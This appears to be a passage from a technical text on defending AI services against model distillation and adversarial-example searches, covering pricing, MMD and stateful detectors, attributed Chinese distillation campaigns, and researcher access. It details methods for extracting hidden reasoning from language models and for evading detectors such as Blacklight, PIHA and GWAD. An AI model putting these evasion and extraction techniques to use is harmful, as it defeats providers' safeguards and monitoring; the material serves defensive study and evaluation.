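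Ordinary prices earn the provider money instead of making customers waste electricity. But a flat subscription can undo the effect of charging for each token, because it is priced for a person who takes breaks. The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes copiers who buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* adds that the copiers' software chooses between providers and access routes partly by price. If a provider raises the price of one route but leaves a cheaper one open, the traffic mostly moves to the cheaper route.

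A service can also charge for requests that it refuses. Suppose each attempt to extract hidden reasoning costs one cent and 0.9 per cent of attempts succeed, the rate OpenAI measured for current requests on GPT-6.2 Astra. If refusals are free, the attacker pays one cent per success. If the service charges for every attempt, the attacker pays for an average of about 111 attempts per success, or $1.11.

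According to The Tribune, Anthropic now charges persistent abusers for blocked queries and caps their usage. Anthropic's billing guide for the launch of Fable 5 explains that the company would usually not charge customers when a safeguard blocked a request and another model answered it.

Charging for each request does little to stop an attacker from searching for a weakness. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger attack. At ten cents per request, the search would have cost about $1,200. Closing the accounts during the search would have done more, provided Anthropic noticed in time.

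These measures also burden people other than attackers. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the company that owns the key pays for the blocked requests. A customer whom the classifier flags by mistake pays for a refusal, and one who often works on suspicious-looking subjects pays repeatedly. Higher prices also exclude people with small budgets before they matter to a large developer. A provider can limit the damage by charging only after repeated blocks, refunding mistakes on appeal and cancelling charges that result from theft. Providers can also lose revenue, and Anthropic acknowledges having turned away a significant amount from malicious networks.

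### Testing the distances between queries

A provider that wants to close accounts early must recognise copying in the traffic. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, calculates the distance between each new picture a customer sends and the most similar earlier picture from that customer that received the same label. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to follow roughly a bell curve for ordinary customers. An attacker who generates pictures by shifting earlier ones by a fixed amount produces many nearly equal distances, which appear as a spike in the curve.

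To measure the departure from a bell curve, PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test. It sorts the distances from smallest to largest, writes d₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th, and computes

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average distance and the constants aᵢ come from the spacing that a true bell curve would give. W is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve, and the system raises an alarm when W drops below a threshold.

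The idea transfers poorly from pictures to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to language model queries. The procedure flagged 51.6 per cent of ordinary users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, which is no better than chance. Copiers of language models often take their prompts from existing text, such as Wikipedia sentences or reading comprehension questions, so the distances between them need not look artificial.

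### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues instead test whether a whole batch of queries covers the same subjects, in the same proportions, as normal traffic. Their detector converts each query in a window of 1,500 into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares the window with samples of the same size from earlier traffic that the provider believes is legitimate.

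The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity score for two embeddings x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The detector averages the results for four values of σ, so that the outcome does not depend on a single choice. Write X for the queries in the window and R for the reference sample. Then

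MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(r, r′) − 2 · mean k(x, r)

where x and x′ are different queries from X, and r and r′ are different queries from R. In words, the detector adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within the reference sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If both come from the same kind of traffic, all the averages are about equal and the result is near zero. Suppose that the average similarity is 0.52 within the window, 0.50 within the reference and 0.47 between them. The result is 0.52 + 0.50 − 0.94 = 0.08.

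Liu and colleagues compared legitimate samples with one another 1,000 times and set the threshold for a suspicious result at the value that 95 per cent of these comparisons stayed below. They then scored each new window by its average MMD² against 20 reference samples. The provider needs no examples of attacks to set this up, which is useful because it rarely knows what the next attack will look like.

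About 5 per cent of legitimate windows should exceed such a threshold, but only 0.3 per cent did. The averaging probably explains the difference, since a mean of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

The tests used 14 pairings of attack prompts with normal queries. Some windows contained only attack prompts, while others also included normal queries, as happens when several customers share a window or an attacker adds normal queries as cover.

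| Attacker's share of the window | Windows detected |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

When attack queries make up 5 per cent of the window, it contains 75 of them and 1,425 normal queries. The detector did much worse with smaller windows, because a small shift in the mix of subjects shows up only in a large sample. In a test on five of the pairings, it caught 74.4 per cent of such mixtures with 1,500 queries but only 1.2 per cent with 100.

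### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a provider examines 10,000 legitimate windows and 10 in which an attacker sent 5 per cent of the queries. At the measured rates, it gets about 30 false alarms and 6 true ones, so one alarm in six is real. The 36 flagged windows contain 54,000 queries. The attacker sent about 450 of them, but the detector does not identify which.

A more sensitive method can leave investigators worse off. The second-best method in the tests, which measures how far individual queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, caught 70.5 per cent of windows with a 5 per cent attacker share but wrongly flagged 14.2 per cent of legitimate ones. In the example, it would produce 7 true alarms and 1,420 false ones.

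The provider can test another window from the same accounts before acting. If the two tests' errors were independent, this would remove nearly all the false alarms and leave three or four of the attackers flagged. But a legitimate customer with unusual interests, such as a firm that translates medical records, would probably fail the second test too. The provider would have to look at something other than the text, such as payment details or timing.

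The choice of window matters just as much. The average account in Anthropic's February campaigns sent fewer than half the queries needed to fill one window, and the users in OpenAI's July spike would fall far short of that, so the provider has to combine accounts. If it combines them at random, the attacker's share of a large service's traffic will usually be far below 5 per cent. If it combines accounts that share a payment method or a network, the share may rise enough for the test to work well. The detector is therefore more useful for examining a group that already looks connected than for finding one.

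Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the detector. An attacker copying a classifier of film reviews used two methods to choose prompts that looked more like normal traffic. Detection at a 5 per cent share fell from 84 per cent to 70 per cent with one method and 78 per cent with the other, but stayed at 100 per cent for shares of 10 per cent or more. The copies' accuracy also dropped, from 76.4 per cent to about 67 per cent. The test covered only one task, and Liu and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker might paraphrase prompts or choose from a larger pool without losing as much accuracy.

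A copying campaign that forwarded real customers' requests would avoid the loss altogether, because its prompts would be normal traffic. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing this.

The detector also depends on clean reference data. When attack prompts made up 1 per cent of the reference pool, detection at a 5 per cent share fell from 59.7 to 31.0 per cent. When they made up 5 per cent of the pool, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of legitimate windows, because legitimate traffic no longer resembled the reference. If copiers have used a service for months, its provider can't safely use last year's log as the reference. It needs queries from customers it has reason to trust, although those customers may not be typical.

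### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on evidence other than the text of the requests. In the February cases, the accounts they attribute to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and followed identical patterns. The investigators traced some of these accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the investigators compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the MiniMax operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours.

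Repeated prompts also helped reveal copying campaigns. A single prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The September report names more companies and describes much larger campaigns. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Its operators added a fixed prompt to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared proxy therefore doesn't prove that two accounts serve the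 same company, and a provider that attributed a whole network to one customer could accuse the wrong company.

According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers as training data. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic found that the forwarded requests contained surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude, rather than using Claude to answer those users.

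A copier might also obtain a model's outputs without querying the provider. Anthropic reports that SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from resellers, who had recorded the conversations of people using Claude through intermediaries. It believes that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company to collect such conversations. Checks on the buyer's accounts can't stop this trade, because the buyer doesn't send the requests and may not have an account. A provider can only try to close the reseller's accounts.

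### The agencies' advice and shared warnings

In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

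The agencies advise American providers to look for accounts whose usage doesn't fit their subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic as heavy as a large business's. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* lists further signals from the advisory, including logins from many network addresses and round-the-clock activity without the pauses a person would take.

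Each of these signals has innocent explanations, so a provider should combine them. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and each of three signals is ten times as common among copiers as among other customers. If the signals are independent, an account that shows all three has about an even chance of belonging to a copier. In practice, the signals often occur together for legitimate reasons. A company that launches an automated agent in the cloud may log in from many addresses, work all night and reach its usage limit on the first day. All three signals are then little better evidence of copying than one, and a ban would cut off a legitimate customer.

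The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, though any such change carries risks for legitimate customers. Finally, they advise AI companies, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models to share information with each other. A copier who divides requests among several providers may stay below each one's threshold, but the same payment card or prompt template will appear in all the providers' logs. The advisory describes software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, so warnings between providers are useful only if they arrive quickly.

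Anthropic said in February that it was sharing indicators of copying campaigns with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI passed its findings from July to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. ASIS International reports that the White House plans to tell companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate.

Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a customer and the others act on the warning without checking, the customer loses access to all of them at once and may never learn why. Sharing technical details rather than names reduces the harm to privacy, but thousands of users at a university may share one network address. Each company that receives a warning should check its own evidence before it bans anyone.

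### How far outsiders can check the accusations

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but the agencies claim that it trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. OpenAI later connected people associated with Moonshot to the July campaign, but it isn't sure that all the operators it saw were a single actor. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October allegations.

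In an April 2026 memo, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Outsiders can't examine the logs, payment records and metadata behind the attributions. Many public statements also draw on the same few disclosures. When Toner (2026) testified to a US Senate committee in April, she took her figures from Anthropic's report and described the traffic as exchanges that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts", so her testimony doesn't independently verify them. The totals can also change as a company links more accounts. Anthropic had earlier counted 29 million queries from Alibaba, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries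 to Clone Claude*.

Some of Anthropic's claims can be checked. Qian's research supports the claim that there is a large resale market. Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning by moving encrypted blocks between conversations, which is the method Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using. Their finding makes the accusation plausible but doesn't show who used the method.

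The advisory's timeline conflicts with public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the conflict, though the stated collection dates would still be wrong. The error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory's details as settled just because three agencies signed it.

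The accusers have a stake in the matter. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on advanced chips, and it presents distillation as a further argument for them. Critics also see a double standard. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This affects how much sympathy the company deserves, but not whether the accounts belonged to its rivals. The strongest public evidence would come from an independent audit of the logs, or from planted facts that later appeared in a rival's model.

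### Access for independent researchers

Independent researchers often need to do what these controls forbid, such as sending thousands of similar prompts, trying to get past safeguards, and comparing answers between accounts. Panfilov and colleagues could not have found their attacks otherwise, and OpenAI confirmed that the attacks were real. A provider that banned such behaviour without exception would lose researchers who find its mistakes.

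Hidden countermeasures can also mislead researchers, who may unknowingly publish measurements of a weakened model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it silently altered answers to requests it suspected were being used for distillation. Researchers objected that this could distort evaluations (WinBuzzer, 2026). Anthropic apologised and began sending such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, which lets researchers exclude those answers. Three months later, the agencies advised altering answers subtly, which would bring the problem back.

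Providers can give researchers access through a vetting programme. Applicants identify themselves and describe their project, and the provider raises their limits and exempts them from automatic bans. This would solve most of the practical difficulties for an established university team. Students, independent testers and researchers in excluded countries would find it harder to qualify, because they may have no institution to vouch for them. Providers also can't make the checks very light, since security research programmes were among the routes fraudsters exploited before Anthropic tightened them.

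Vetting also lets a company choose who examines its products. It could reject a critic, delay an application until after a launch or attach conditions to publication. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold the sizes of its newer models, which protected a trade secret without hiding the flaw, but other conditions might hide flaws. An outside panel could judge applications by published criteria within a fixed time, and the company could promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules.

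Approved researchers also need some ordinary accounts, because they can't tell how the service treats the public if they test only through a special account with higher limits and fewer filters. The provider could let them open ordinary accounts under a sealed registration, which its staff would consult only before closing an account.

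## Detecting a search for adversarial examples from the query history

A search for an adversarial example leaves a long series of near-duplicate pictures in the query history, rather than the unusual mix of subjects that detectors of copying look for. Each near-duplicate may look harmless by itself, so checking pictures one at a time can miss all of them. A provider can instead keep a record of earlier queries and compare each new query with it, which researchers call stateful detection. This doesn't help against a transfer attack, which may reach the service as a single query.

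### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen and colleagues proposed a detector in 2019 that keeps a separate history for each account. It handles a new picture in four steps:

1. A small neural network, the encoder E, converts the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector measures the distance between this list and the list for each earlier picture from the same account.
3. It averages the distances to the 50 nearest pictures.
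4. If the average is below a threshold τ, it flags the query and clears the account's history. The provider then closes the account.

The rule is therefore to flag x when

(1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ < τ

where the xᵢ are the 50 nearest earlier pictures. The detector compares encodings because moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change most of its colour values, although a person sees no difference. To make the encoder ignore such changes, the researchers trained it to reduce

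‖E(x) − E(x⁺)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(y) − E(y⁻)‖²)

where x⁺ is a shifted, rotated or brightened copy of x, and y and y⁻ are two different pictures. The first part pulls copies together, and the second pushes different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches m. Keeping encodings also means that the provider doesn't have to store customers' pictures.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the classifier's training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. They then ran the Boundary Attack and NES against their classifier of small photographs. The detector flagged the average Boundary Attack 288 times before it succeeded, and the average NES attack 6,377 times. In both cases this was one flag for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for the comparison. An attacker who loses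 an account at each flag would need hundreds of accounts to get one picture past the classifier.

The detector protects only against attackers who need to alter a particular picture. The classifier was 92 per cent accurate, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could send unrelated photographs and expect an error after about 13 tries.

### Disguising the queries

Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector with a method they call query blinding. The attacker wants to know the label of a picture x without sending x or anything close to it. They send a disguised version, such as a brighter or rotated copy, and assume x would have received the same label. A stronger disguise is harder to detect but makes this assumption less reliable.

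The researchers tested eight simple disguises and a neural network trained to produce versions of a query that differ widely from each other but keep the same label. They also tested an attack that trains a rough local copy of the classifier on widely spaced queries, then searches for the adversarial example on the copy. The query and flag counts below are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Flags |
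| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack, no disguise | 100% | 14,700 | 288 |
| NES, mild brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| NES, disguised by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary Attack, disguised by a neural network | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Search on a local copy | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The best disguise reduced the number of flags by two thirds, but the attacker still needed about 100 accounts. Much of the detection depended on the encoder. A detector that compared colour values directly, without the encoder, raised only 12 flags against the neural network disguise.

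These results apply to services that return only labels. If a service returns scores, an attacker can pick a random direction r, send two pictures far from x along it, and calculate backwards:

score at x ≈ y₀ + (d/ε)(y₀ − y₁)

Here y₀ is the score at distance d from x, and y₁ is the score slightly further out, at distance d + ε. If the scores are 0.950 at a distance of 0.50 and 0.948 at 0.55, the score at x is about 0.950 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.970. This works because a neural network's scores often change at a nearly constant rate over short distances. The two pictures are close to each other, but they don't trigger the detector because it averages over 50 neighbours and the attacker chooses a new direction for each pair. Chen and colleagues confirmed that NES could get past their detector in this way. Returning only labels prevents this, as well as making each answer less informative.

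### Matching fingerprints across accounts

An attacker with many accounts can divide a search among them, so that no single account's history shows much of it. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) proposed keeping one shared history for all accounts. This requires comparing queries quickly, since a large service may receive millions a day. Comparing one medium-sized photograph with a million others, pixel by pixel, took 23 minutes on their server.

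Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 numbers. It rounds the colour values to a few levels, which removes faint noise, and arranges them in one long row. It then runs every group of 20 neighbouring values through a hash function, which converts the group into a number that looks random. Identical groups always give the same number, but changing one level in a group gives an unrelated number. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest numbers and flags a new picture if it shares more than 25 of them with any earlier picture.

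The following example uses ten pixels, groups of three and fingerprints of four numbers. The second picture is the first with faint noise added, and the hash values are invented.

| | First picture | Second picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 12, 60, 130, 210, 90, 30, 170, 240, 148, 75 | 14, 58, 131, 208, 93, 28, 171, 238, 151, 74 |
| Level (steps of 50) | 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3, 4, 3, 1 |
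| Hashes of the eight groups | 37, 81, 15, 62, 94, 28, 70, 53 | 37, 81, 15, 62, 94, 28, 11, 46 |
| Fingerprint (four largest) | 94, 81, 70, 62 | 94, 81, 62, 46 |

The noise altered every pixel, but only one, which went from 148 to 151, crossed into another level. That changed only the last two of the eight groups. The fingerprints share three of their four numbers, so the second picture counts as a near-duplicate. An unrelated picture would rarely contain the same groups of 20 values, except in areas of plain colour. For pictures of handwritten digits, which have large black backgrounds, Li and colleagues used groups of 50 instead.

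The provider mixes a secret random value into every hash, so even an attacker who knows the method can't calculate which groups will end up in the fingerprint. Finding a match takes a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grows with the number of stored pictures.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On the small photographs, Blacklight flagged between 69 and 99.6 per cent of each attack's queries, while the detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2 per cent. The older detector flags at most one query in 51, so it could hardly have scored higher. It relies on the provider to close accounts, but the comparison assumed that attackers could replace them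 freely.

PIHA, which Choi, Shin and Choi published in 2023, also keeps a shared history but uses perceptual hashing. Unlike an ordinary hash, which changes completely when its input changes slightly, a perceptual hash is designed to be nearly the same for pictures that look alike. PIHA smooths the picture, separates colour from brightness, and divides it into small blocks. In each block it records local binary patterns, which show whether the pixels around a point are brighter or darker than the point. Making the whole picture slightly brighter leaves most of these comparisons unchanged. PIHA then counts how many digits of the new hash differ from the most similar stored hash.

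### What attackers learn from rejections

A service that refuses near-duplicates also reveals how similar queries can be before it refuses them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attacker sends 20 versions of a picture with random noise of a given strength and counts the rejections. If there are too many, the attacker tries stronger noise, and otherwise weaker noise. Each round halves the range of possible strengths, so ten rounds, or 200 queries, find roughly the weakest noise that the service accepts. The attacker then runs an ordinary search at this strength and replaces any query that the service still rejects with a new random one. The attacker tunes the search's step size in the same way.

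A small increase in noise can defeat Blacklight's fingerprints. If the noise moves 2 per cent of the colour values to another level, a group of 20 values stays unchanged with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. The two pictures then share about two thirds of their hashes, and Blacklight flags the second. If the noise moves 4 per cent of the values, the probability falls to 44 per cent, so the pictures share fewer than half of their hashes and Blacklight misses the second. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) doubled the noise setting of the adapted NES attack from 0.005 to 0.010, and its success rate against Blacklight rose from 1.5 to 94.5 per cent.

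Feng and colleagues adapted six attacks, including NES, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Square and SurFree. Square uses scores and alters random squares of the picture. SurFree uses only labels and tries random directions without estimating a gradient. The table gives the strongest results for each defence that rejects queries. IIoT-SDA detects malicious software in industrial equipment by arranging a program's bytes as a picture and examining it.

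| Defence | Test data | Attack | Success before | Success after | Queries after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight | Small photographs | NES | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | Photographs in 1,000 categories | NES | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA | Small photographs | Square | 29% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | Photographs in 1,000 categories | SurFree | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA | Industrial malware | HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 985 |

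The defences were weaker than the "before" figures suggest, because the unmodified attacks stopped at the first rejection. When SurFree retried with another random query, without any tuning, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time against Blacklight on the small photographs and every time against PIHA on the larger ones. NES and HopSkipJump gained little from retrying and needed the tuning. Even when adapted, HopSkipJump fooled the larger classifier behind Blacklight only half the time and took about 27,600 queries. Feng and colleagues estimated that the defences added less than $1 to the cost of most attacks, and about $18 at most.

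Evading the detector by Chen and colleagues required no such adaptation, because attacks had become much shorter. SurFree succeeded with an average of 146 queries spread over three accounts, and Square with 67 queries over two. These counts include a short test of whether accounts share a history, in which the attacker sends one picture repeatedly until the service reacts, then sends it from another account. SurFree and Square had an easier task than the attacks in the 2019 experiment, since any wrong label counted as a success. But HopSkipJump, which had to produce a chosen label, also succeeded every time and needed only 21 accounts.

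Feng and colleagues tried several repairs. When they made Blacklight stricter, the attacks adjusted to the new setting and each still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. When they combined Blacklight with PIHA, the Square attack still succeeded 95 per cent of the time. They also tested text, where Blacklight had stopped an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They adapted this attack to add and remove words and spaces until the service stopped rejecting its queries, and it then succeeded 78 per cent of the time. It changed about a fifth of the words, which a reader might well notice.

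### Looking at the changes between queries

An attacker can keep queries far enough apart to seem unrelated, but they still come from the same search. Query provenance analysis, a later defence, therefore records how each query relates to earlier ones and judges the pattern of relationships over the whole sequence.

Park and colleagues instead study how the picture changes from one query to the next. Their detector, GWAD, takes three successive queries and calculates the two changes between them:

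δ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and δ₂ = x₃ − x₂

It then computes the cosine of the angle between the changes, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that an attacker sends one picture x with three random noise patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ of equal length L. Subtracting one query from the next removes x, which leaves δ₁ = u₂ − u₁ and δ₂ = u₃ − u₂. Random patterns with thousands of values are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so the products of different patterns vanish and δ₁·δ₂ = −L². Each change has length √2·L. The cosine is therefore

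−L² / (√2·L × √2·L) = −0.5

The result doesn't depend on L, so stronger noise doesn't hide it. If the attacker sends each pattern followed by its opposite, as NES often does, the same calculation gives about −0.71. Park and colleagues found peaks at these values in the traffic of HopSkipJump and NES respectively, while the values for ordinary pictures were widely spread.

GWAD collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network trained to recognise six attacks. In tests it detected more than 99 per cent of the attack traffic on two sets of photographs. It also recognised QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump, and SurFree, neither of which had been in its training data. Against the attacks adapted by Feng and colleagues, it did far better than the older defences:

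| Adapted attack | Success against Blacklight | Success against PIHA | Success against GWAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 75% | 71% | 0% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| Square | 96% | 100% | 5% |

Feng and colleagues designed these attacks to keep queries apart, without trying to disguise the direction of the changes. An attacker who knows about GWAD can insert unrelated pictures between the attack queries, which breaks up the pattern. Detection stayed perfect up to 1.5 unrelated pictures per attack query, fell to about 80 per cent at two, and was close to zero at ten. On a busy service, other customers' pictures arrive between the attacker's own and break up the pattern even if the attacker inserts none. Sorting the traffic by account would restore the sequence, but only if the attacker uses few accounts.

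Park and colleagues therefore added a filter that reduces each picture to a rough outline and passes the picture to GWAD only if its outline resembles one of the last 100. This raised detection to over 99 per cent even with ten unrelated pictures per attack query. In that test, the attack queries arrived in groups of ten. An attacker who sent them singly, with more than 100 unrelated pictures between them, would probably evade a filter that checks only the last 100 outlines, but would need over 100 times as many queries.

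Newer attacks continue to evade older detectors. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack whose randomised version evades Blacklight by not producing matching fingerprints. Blacklight detected competing attacks in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

An evaluation published in June 2026 examined several stateful defences whose designers had claimed complete robustness, and found both shared weaknesses and ones specific to each system. Its attack, DazzlePatch, replaces the picture's border in every query while searching for changes to the centre. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a border six pixels wide covers 61 per cent of the area, so replacing it can make two queries look mostly different. The attack restores the original border at the end, so the final picture differs only slightly from the original. Detection rates fell substantially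 for several of the defences. Adding random resized cropping, in which the service cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it, reduced the attacks' success by up to 26.5 per cent, which is useful but leaves many attacks working.

### Counting flagged queries

Researchers usually compare attacks by the number of queries they need, but a provider charges a fraction of a cent for an ordinary query and may close the account after a flagged one. If a query costs p and replacing an account costs c, an attack with N queries and F flags costs

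p·N + c·F

If queries cost $1.50 per thousand, as Google's image service charged when Chen and colleagues wrote, and a new account costs an assumed $5, the undisguised Boundary Attack costs about $22 for queries and $1,440 for accounts. With the neural network disguise, the attack needs more than twice as many queries, which raises their cost to $51, but the cost of accounts falls to $1,200. The disguised attack is cheaper for each successful run, but its failed runs would use up the saving.

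Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue for this reason that researchers should count flagged queries. The argument applies even without a stateful detector, because a service may close the account of anyone who keeps uploading pictures that its filter labels "banned". Suppose an attacker wants to locate the filter's boundary among 1,024 positions between an allowed picture and a banned one. Repeatedly halving the range takes 10 queries, about five of which return "banned". The attacker could instead start from the allowed picture and move 32 positions at a time until the label changes, then go back one step and move one position at a time. This takes up to 64 queries but produces only two "banned" labels. At the prices above, halving costs about $25 and the slower search about $10.

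A provider that ranked the two searches by total queries would therefore get the order wrong. But the slower search sends more near-duplicates, so a stateful detector makes it harder for the attacker to save accounts this way.

### Legitimate near-duplicates

A stricter detector catches more attacks and also rejects more ordinary customers. Hooda and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically in 2023 for stateful defences in general. With a distance threshold τ, the two rates are

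detection rate = P(distance between attack queries < τ)

false positive rate = P(distance between legitimate queries < τ)

Raising τ increases both. The attacker can respond by spacing the queries further apart, but ordinary customers don't know the threshold and can't adjust to it. The defender gains only if the attack stops working before τ reaches the distances common among legitimate pictures. Feng and colleagues found that the stricter setting of Blacklight raised the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent on about a million small pictures, while all the attacks still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. At those rates, a service with ten million legitimate queries a day would reject 90,000 of them instead of 20,000.

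Even these rates assume that customers send unrelated pictures. A security camera or a video editor sends successive frames that hardly differ. Park and colleagues measured how often each detector wrongly flagged several kinds of harmless pictures:

| Pictures sent | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs in random order | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| City scenes filmed from a car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
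| Infrared pictures taken from the air | 16.92% | Needs colour | 1.29% |
| People's heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

A service protected by Blacklight would reject about a quarter of the film frames a customer sent. The provider could exempt accounts registered for video, but an attacker could register for video too.

Shared histories create another problem for a picture filter, because thousands of people may upload the same popular picture. Identical copies have identical fingerprints, so Blacklight would flag every copy after the first. The provider can answer exact copies with the stored label, which gives an attacker no new information. Cropped and captioned versions are harder to handle because they differ from one another much as an attacker's queries do.

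None of these experiments used traffic from a real service. Chen and colleagues set their threshold on training images, and the tests of Blacklight, PIHA and GWAD used public image datasets. Real customers also resend a file after a network error or try several edits of one image, and nobody has published how often. A provider would have to run a detector on its own traffic for some weeks, without acting on the alarms, before it could choose a threshold.

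### Storing the history and responding to a match

Most services can afford the storage these detectors need. A Blacklight fingerprint contains 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need 1.6 gigabytes. For the older detector, Chen and colleagues considered a customer who sends 1,800 queries a minute without pause. Storing that customer's encodings for 100 hours would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost 14 cents a month.

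How long the system keeps its query history determines how long an attacker has to wait. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the history once a day and changing the secret value in the hashes at the same time. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue the next day, but the fastest attack in their test would then have taken 1,092 days. However, the attacker could work on a thousand pictures in parallel and finish them all in the same time. The estimate also predates the attacks by Feng and colleagues, which don't require waiting.

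A history limited by number is easier for an attacker to clear. If the detector keeps an account's last 10,000 queries, an attacker who can predict the next flag can first send 10,000 random pictures to push out the earlier queries. For an attack that caused 97 flags, Chen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 for an attack on an unprotected service.

The provider also has to decide what to do when a query matches. Li and colleagues chose to reject the query, because this hardly harms a customer flagged by mistake and works even if the attacker has many accounts. However, the attacker learns from each rejection that the query was too close to an earlier one. Closing the account hinders the attacker more, but a false alarm cuts off a legitimate customer completely.

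Giving random labels to suspicious queries creates other problems. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker could send the same banned picture twice, unaltered, and receive "allowed" the second time. An attacker could also recognise random answers by their inconsistency.

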